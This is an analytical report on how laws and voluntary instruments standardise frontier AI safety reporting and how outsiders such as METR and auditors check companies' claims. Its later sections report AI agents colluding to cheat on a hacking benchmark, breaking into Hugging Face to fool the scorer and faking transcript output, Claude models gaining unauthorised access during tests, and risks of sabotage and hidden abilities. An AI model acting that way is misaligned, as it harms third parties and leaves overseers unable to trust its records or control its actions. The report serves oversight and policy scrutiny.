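Rating organisations depend on what companies choose to publish. Governments and international bodies have begun to narrow that choice through an OECD questionnaire, a European code of practice, and laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Rules like these can standardise reports to three degrees. They can require companies to use the same headings, such as "testing" and "security". They can also require the same definitions, so that "catastrophe" means the same amount of harm in every report. Or they can require the same measurements, with every company running the same tests under the same conditions. Readers need the same measurements to compare two scores, but none of the five instruments requires them.

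| Instrument | Who reports | To whom | On what | If a company doesn't | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD questionnaire | Any company that volunteers | The public | Set questions on risk, security, governance and other subjects | No penalty | Open since February 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
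| California's SB 53 | Companies with frontier models; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The public and the state's emergency office | Safety framework, a report on each model, incidents, risks of internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | The public and an office of the state's financial regulator | As in California, plus registration | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
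| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | The public, the state's emergency agency and its attorney general | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | As in New York | Most duties start on 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |

Under all five, the company describes its review in its own words. Two also call for outside accounts. The EU code requires a company's report on a model to include any available reports from independent evaluators, and Illinois will require an auditor's report.

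### Same question, different answers

The OECD asks companies how they test whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes three methods: people attack the product by hand, software generates many variations on their attacks, and AI tools measure how often the product creates harmful content and how severe that content is. Microsoft's central AI Red Team does the manual testing for high-risk products. For other products, the team that built the product usually does it, and Microsoft checks the results before launch.

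This answer is informative about methods, but it doesn't include a result that would keep a product in development or name the person who would decide. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds, under its framework for advanced models, a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. A reader has to combine the two answers, and neither defines a sufficient reduction.

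OpenAI could answer the same question by describing the sequence of reports in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic could identify the executives who approve its risk reports. Both answers would be truthful and relevant, but readers would find it hard to compare them with each other or with Microsoft's description of its testing methods.

Some of the OECD's questions make companies' answers even harder to compare. One asks about the use of risk metrics, access to channels for reporting problems, and rewards for people who report them, all at once. Another asks whether a company uses incident reports to help identify risks, and Microsoft's whole answer was "yes". Such answers are easy to count across companies, but a company that read one report last year could give the same answer as one that redesigned its tests after every incident.

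### What the European code adds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet those duties. A company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet the duties and demonstrate compliance some other way.

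The code goes further than the OECD's questions because it names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. By the time it puts a model on the European market, it must also send the AI Office a report that includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

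Those samples could help officials judge whether two companies' biology tests are equally hard. But the companies still choose the tests, the point at which each tier begins, and how much risk they will accept. The public also sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

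### One definition in three states

The American state laws do more to standardise definitions. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

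- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same definition, almost word for word. New York's governor signed a different version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. She then negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article with one close to California's law.

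Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model emerging among the states, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The laws use similar definitions but impose different duties. For example, California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours.

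The legal definition of catastrophe covers much smaller disasters than some companies' definitions do. If a model helped someone kill 200 people with a chemical weapon, that would be a catastrophe under all three laws, but it would fall well short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that OpenAI calls severe harm.

In other respects the definition is narrow. If a criminal closely directs a model throughout a cyberattack, the attack doesn't fit the second category because it has human oversight, although company thresholds for hacking often cover this kind of help. The definition also omits manipulation, and a thousand separate incidents with one death each wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

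The definition also limits one common argument about marginal risk. A company may leave out the risk from information that is already public in a similar form in a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a textbook. It may not leave out a risk just because a rival's chatbot provides similar information, although several companies' own frameworks let them take rivals' models into account.

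Even two companies that use the same definition can reach different conclusions, because none of the laws specifies how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material". One company might consider a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 material, and another might not.

The laws' shared definition of a critical safety incident also needs interpretation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and no resulting deaths or injuries have come to light. The break-in would therefore probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if it happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability but hadn't designed the test to make them attack another company, so a lawyer could argue for or against applying this exclusion.

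### What companies still define for themselves

The California, Illinois and New York laws list the same ten subjects for a large company's safety framework, including thresholds, safeguards, security, outside assessment and internal use. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of California's law, SB 53, "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

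This leaves each company to decide:

- how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold;
- which tests to use;
- how well the safeguards have to work;
- who approves a release;
- how much outsiders take part;
- how much a model must change before it needs a new report.

A company that breaks its own framework can be fined. Suppose one company promises to delay every release until outside experts have tested the safeguards, and another promises only to "consider" outside testing. If both release a model without outside testing, only the first has broken the law. Its lawyers would then have good reason to recommend the weaker wording, which the company could legally adopt by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

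This is a serious weakness in the laws, but penalising broken promises is still useful. Readers have more reason to trust a company's claim that it followed its framework when a materially false claim is illegal. The laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and far less for the largest. A large company may worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit by a state attorney general than about the fine. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company with €10 billion in revenue could face a fine of €300 million.

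Enforcement also depends on someone finding the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks and report a violation. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York will also publish a list of the large companies that have registered, so readers will at least know which ones accept that the law covers them.

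Illinois will require yearly audits to address the problem, though it is not yet clear that auditors can do the job. The auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, and must assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish the audit report with redactions. But a company that promised very little can get a good result if the auditor checks it against its own framework. Both companies in the example above could pass if the first one had changed its wording in time.

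Illinois also requires large companies to publish their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". That should make the summaries easier to collect, but they will still be hard to compare unless companies also agree on what to put in them. One summary may give a percentage where another gives a verbal judgement.

Officials will receive some information that the public won't. In all three states, large companies must send officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Public-records laws don't apply to these reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then notice if one company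 examines internal use much more closely than another. The public will get only anonymous, combined information about incidents, which can't be used to compare companies.

### A second framework beside the first

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the new rules by publishing separate compliance documents. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to its legal obligations.

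The companies' compliance documents overlap more in the dangers they cover than their main frameworks do. The table uses Anthropic's December 2025 description of its compliance framework, which Anthropic has since revised.

| Danger | Anthropic, main framework | Anthropic, compliance framework | OpenAI, main framework | OpenAI, compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
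| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Yes | Under study | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Under study | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Not listed | No | Yes |

The compliance documents are easier to compare for a reader who wants to know whether both companies consider nuclear weapons. OpenAI's document covers the same four risks as the EU code, so the code seems to have influenced at least the headings.

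For most other questions, the new documents give readers more to check. Readers still need the Preparedness Framework to find out who approves an OpenAI release, and readers of Anthropic's documents have to work out whether a threshold in one corresponds to a threshold in the other. Comparing the two companies can now mean reading four frameworks instead of two.

Having a separate compliance document also makes it less clear which promises a state can enforce. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". If only the compliance document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, California might not be able to fine the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. A court could disagree, and a misleading public statement about either document might still be illegal. But a company has a reason to limit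 the legal document to its safest promises and put the most ambitious ones in the voluntary document.

Keeping a voluntary document alongside the legal framework is defensible, because a company that had to include every voluntary promise in the framework might stop making the more ambitious ones. The two documents would be less confusing if each company published a table showing which promises appear in both and which are only voluntary.

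### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (its official name, according to Duball). It contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on dates in December. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears in xAI's place.

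By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

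Deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has done anything. By January, reporters can ask all six companies for the name of their auditor. But the announced deadlines don't require the companies to adopt the same internal standards or give their auditors the same task, so two companies could truthfully say they had hired an auditor for very different work. Anthropic might count the yearly check it already commissions on whether it followed its procedures, while another company might hire a security firm to test its monitoring software.

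The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and it carries no legal penalty. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may do the work.

### What an ISO certificate covers

Companies can also get certified under the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, as Microsoft has. A certifier checks that the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, reviews its own performance and corrects problems. The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, so a hospital can be certified under it too.

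An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has an organised process and that an outsider has looked at it. A customer could reasonably prefer a certified supplier to one with no documented process. But the standard doesn't set a level of acceptable risk or a test that a model must pass. One certified company could accept one harmful reply in 1,000 and another only one in 100,000, provided each followed its own process.

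The company also chooses what the certificate covers. Microsoft's covers Copilot, for example, but is not evidence about a new model outside its scope. Even for a covered product, the certificate doesn't show that reviewers made the right decision about a particular release.

### Should governments standardise more now?

In SB 53, California's legislature found that some companies' reports weren't "consistent and sufficient" and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law standardised the subjects that reports cover and some definitions, but let companies decide the substance.

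The longer companies go without a common method, the more expensive it becomes to adopt one, because each company builds its own tests and trains its staff to use them. Regulators who collect reports in different forms will also struggle to spot trends. Microsoft, which has to report under several systems, supports standards for risk assessment. In its reply to the OECD, it says these standards should specify what types of tests companies need, how to show that the tests are reliable, and what evidence to expect.

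The best argument for caution comes from the same reply, in which Microsoft describes scientifically valid ways of testing generative AI as "nascent and rapidly evolving" and warns that many popular benchmarks become less valid over time and translate poorly to real use. Astra's perfect score on known software flaws, for example, was probably due in part to memorised answers. A law requiring companies to report results on that benchmark would also have given them a reason to train their models for it and neglect better tests.

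A mistake in a definition can also spread from one state's law to another. New York and Illinois copied California's requirement that harm come from a single incident, so if that requirement turns out to exclude an important danger, three legislatures will have to amend their laws.

These are strong objections to writing a particular test into law, but much weaker objections to a common definition of harm or a common way of describing tests, such as stating how many tries the model had. A regulator can keep the definition and the reporting format fixed while the tests change, and companies can still report additional results.

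The state laws differ in how easily officials could take that step. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. New York's law lets its new office add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without another vote in the legislature.

The federal government could also produce common measurements by testing several companies' models and publishing the results. But the administration reportedly told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses models, to stop publishing its findings, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

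## Whether outsiders can check what companies report

Laws and questionnaires can make companies answer the same questions, but somebody still has to check whether the answers are true. How much an outsider can check depends mainly on what the company lets them see. For example, an outsider would need access to internal records to tell that a published report omits the worst incident, although anyone can notice that a company never published a report it had promised.

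| What the outsider can use | What it can confirm | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company published what it promised, and whether its documents agree | Anything the company didn't write down |
| The released model | How the product behaves with its safeguards on | What the model could do without them |
| The model before release, with some safeguards off | Roughly how capable the model is | Whether the company acted on the results |
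| The unredacted risk report | Whether the argument holds together, and whether the redactions mislead | Whether the report matches the underlying records |
| Internal records | What happened in particular tests and incidents | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Staff | Pressure, disagreement, and problems no inspector thought to ask about | How typical one person's experience was |

### Checking promises against public documents

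In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on what companies had published. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched, partly with an AI search tool, for documents that each of the 16 signatories had published before the end of 2024. A company got a point on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

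The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on the three indicators about protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights well without saying so. Some signers also largely don't develop their own models. But companies could probably reveal more about their security without helping thieves, as Wang and colleagues argue. They recommend that companies publicly report what they did to meet each commitment, for example six months after making it.

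Public documents are better evidence of whether a company kept its promise when the promise was to publish something. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its model card until August. Google had promised the White House public reports on its important new models, but people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before its model card appeared. Google defended the delay by saying the early version was experimental. In both cases outsiders could see that the report was missing, but could not tell whether the company had skipped any tests.

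### Testing the model

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and researchers find many jailbreaks this way. But testers need the company's help to learn what a model can do without its safeguards or to find problems before release.

Companies described that help in their answers to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI and Meta had given at least one outside tester a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind only switched off the relevant filters. The model could still refuse, so testers might have missed some of its abilities. All three companies limited how many requests testers could send, though the limits were higher than for ordinary customers. Two companies reported that their longest continuous test lasted between two and three weeks.

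The model that outsiders test may also differ from the one the public gets. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card. The changes may well have made no difference to safety, but readers of the card couldn't judge that without knowing about them. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version they tested.

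### Reading the full argument

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but to learn how the company weighed that danger, testers need to see its reasoning, including the parts it removes before publication. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with this kind of access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff. In March 2026, METR reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. For that review, it saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

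This kind of access can expose simple mistakes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the sample was small and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before being able to automate it fully.

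If METR had seen only the report's evidence, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It eventually agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests.

### Why METR agreed with Anthropic but faulted its report

METR reached a similar verdict in October 2026 about a more worrying risk, that Anthropic's own models might act against the company's wishes in important settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about this risk into eight claims. They include claims that the models probably have no strong abilities hidden from testers, that a severe and widespread fault is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from many of the remaining problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating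 of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They read only the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

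METR's best guess was that the risk really was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan without getting caught is fairly safe whatever it is trying to do. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, while good safeguards might work for longer.

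Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Suppose a reader starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the risk is higher than "low", and that Anthropic's methods always give a rating of "low" when the risk really is low. The value of the rating then depends on how often the methods miss a higher risk:

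| Chance that the methods miss a higher risk | Reader's estimate after a "low" rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 ÷ 0.91, or about 1% |
| 60% | 0.06 ÷ 0.96, or about 6% |
| 100% | 0.10 ÷ 1.00, or 10% |

A "low" risk rating removes most of the reader's worry if the methods behind it are good, but none if they would have rated any model "low". This example is hypothetical, but it shows how METR could agree with a conclusion and still find the case for it weak.

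The public version of the report also left out examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of that version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, even if everything they read was true.

That matters because the public version looks candid. For instance, Anthropic admitted that in one case agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, finds the company open about its problems, assuming it didn't leave out the worst ones. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters. The gap had made an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks too favourable, and readers of that assessment had no way of knowing.

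In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Crossing a threshold can trigger new duties, so a disagreement like this can matter even when both sides think the models are safe for now.

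### Looking at the records

A well-argued report can still rest on incomplete records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August found that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which revealed a fourth incident.

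Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. The company deserves credit for correcting its account, but it found the fourth incident only because outsiders were about to examine its records. That is a good argument for giving outsiders access.

Inspecting several companies at once also makes them easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the participation of all four. Because one evaluator examined the companies over the same period, readers didn't have to reconcile each company's own definitions. METR documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved, according to The Decoder. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps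 in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

### What readers knew before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let outsiders inspect some of its records after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found.

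The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. They worked out a way to produce the answers within four hours, but they wrongly believed the scoring software would reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

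Some agents also tampered with the evidence by faking the output of a command in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The fakes the investigators saw were obvious tests, and the investigators found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original transcripts for that week. Still, inspectors who rely on such records now have to consider whether the models could have changed them.

OpenAI's earlier disclosures gave readers little warning that the company left some tests unmonitored. It had told the Future of Life Institute that it monitored "all standard internal coding agent deployments", including the agents' reasoning. That may have been true, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and readers couldn't have found out what "standard" excluded. After the attack, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

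Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators could study how the agents behaved, but not how well the company's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Greenblatt says the investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report on the incident before the company published it and didn't check its claims. The two reports therefore can't be treated as confirming each other.

### What "independent" can mean

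Companies describe many of these evaluators as independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. By that definition, an evaluator can be independent even if the company chooses it, limits what it investigates and can remove parts of its findings.

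METR takes no payment from companies for these assessments, though for the Hugging Face investigation OpenAI supplied AI use that METR valued at about $400,000. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed METR and the American and British government institutes as testers with no financial ties to it, but did not list Irregular, Apollo Research or SecureBio. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators and says the payment never depends on their conclusions. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, though payment doesn't necessarily corrupt an evaluator, since companies also pay their financial auditors.

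Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies have had a commercial partnership since December 2025, so Accenture's independence is harder to establish than METR's. However, Accenture is large enough to withstand losing one partner.

In nearly all these cases, the company picked the evaluator. Google DeepMind checks its testers for conflicts of interest, but it does the checking itself. A company can get a favourable result even from a good evaluator by giving it a narrow question.

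OpenAI told the Institute that testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and that it makes the final decision on what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of what testers found. According to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's in October 2026 and can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to remove some sensitive details, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

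METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts, and conversations with staff | Redact | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report | Redact or block publication | Nothing |
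| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted a great deal from the review for which METR had seen the most information, but nothing from the one for which METR had seen the least, partly because evaluators with more access learn more secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

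When a company makes redactions, METR keeps the right to say so and to disclose whether its own findings depended on the missing material. It could also still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers then know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

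In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a company might have to withdraw from auditing it.

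METR's reviews are evidence against the strongest version of this charge, since an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have called its report "far from adequate". The objection about authority is harder to answer, because nobody knows what METR would do if it expected to lose its access over a harsh report.

### Hearing from staff

Employees may know things that an inspector might not know to ask about, such as which test a manager cancelled or that a reviewer objected and was overruled. They can report these things inside the company, to a regulator or to the press, but each route depends on their being able to speak without losing their jobs or savings.

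Companies have sometimes made it difficult for employees to speak out. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. The Institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to adopt and publish whistleblowing policies.

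Unlike a voluntary policy, California's SB 53 legally requires large companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it. But the law's special protections wouldn't cover an engineer who came across a hidden test result but didn't work on safety risks. That engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

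Staff reports are also limited as evidence because an employee may have seen only part of a decision, misunderstood it or resented the outcome. Outsiders can seldom get the documents they would need to check the employee's account. A tip is most useful when an inspector with access to the records can follow it up.

### Audits with levels of assurance

In its reviews, METR mostly judges whether a company's argument is convincing. In an audit, an independent party uses stated criteria to check whether the company did what it says it did. Illinois and the White House accord both call for auditors, but "audited" could mean anything from a week of reading documents to a permanent team inside the company.

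*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels as a remedy. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. If auditors stated their level, readers could see how thorough the audit behind a favourable result was. METR's October review, based on a single document, would warrant a lower level than an assessment by a team with access to internal data.

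METR has proposed a more targeted check. Companies would systematically log incidents in which their agents misbehaved and investigate the most serious ones in depth to find out what drove the behaviour and how training had produced it. The Decoder reports that independent researchers would ideally conduct the investigations or at least review the results. Each investigation would start with evidence that something went wrong, so it could examine a week-long problem that a yearly audit might miss.

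Cost is one objection to deeper audits. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 worth of AI, mostly on one week of agents' activity. The investigators also needed two return visits to OpenAI because the two days they had planned there were too short. The largest companies can easily afford this, but a small one might not, so it makes sense to require the deepest audits only of companies with the most capable models.

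Secrecy is an obstacle to outside audits. An auditor who works for several companies learns secrets that each wants to keep from the others, and becomes a target for spies and thieves. Companies can reduce this risk by having auditors work on company premises and equipment, as Anthropic does with METR. An auditor can also publish its conclusion and level of assurance without the evidence, but readers then have to trust the auditor, so its independence matters more.

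The shortage of skilled auditors may be the biggest obstacle to outside checks. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests. Ordinary auditing firms have few people with this expertise, and many people who do have it once worked at AI companies or have friends there.

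Even skilled auditors can't read every transcript. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need almost 13 years to get through the 9.2 million that Anthropic had Claude review. Auditors therefore have to use AI too. The Hugging Face investigators relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, the AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and the investigators caught the problem only by checking the model's work. Auditors could lower this risk by having models from several companies read the same transcripts and by checking a random sample themselves.
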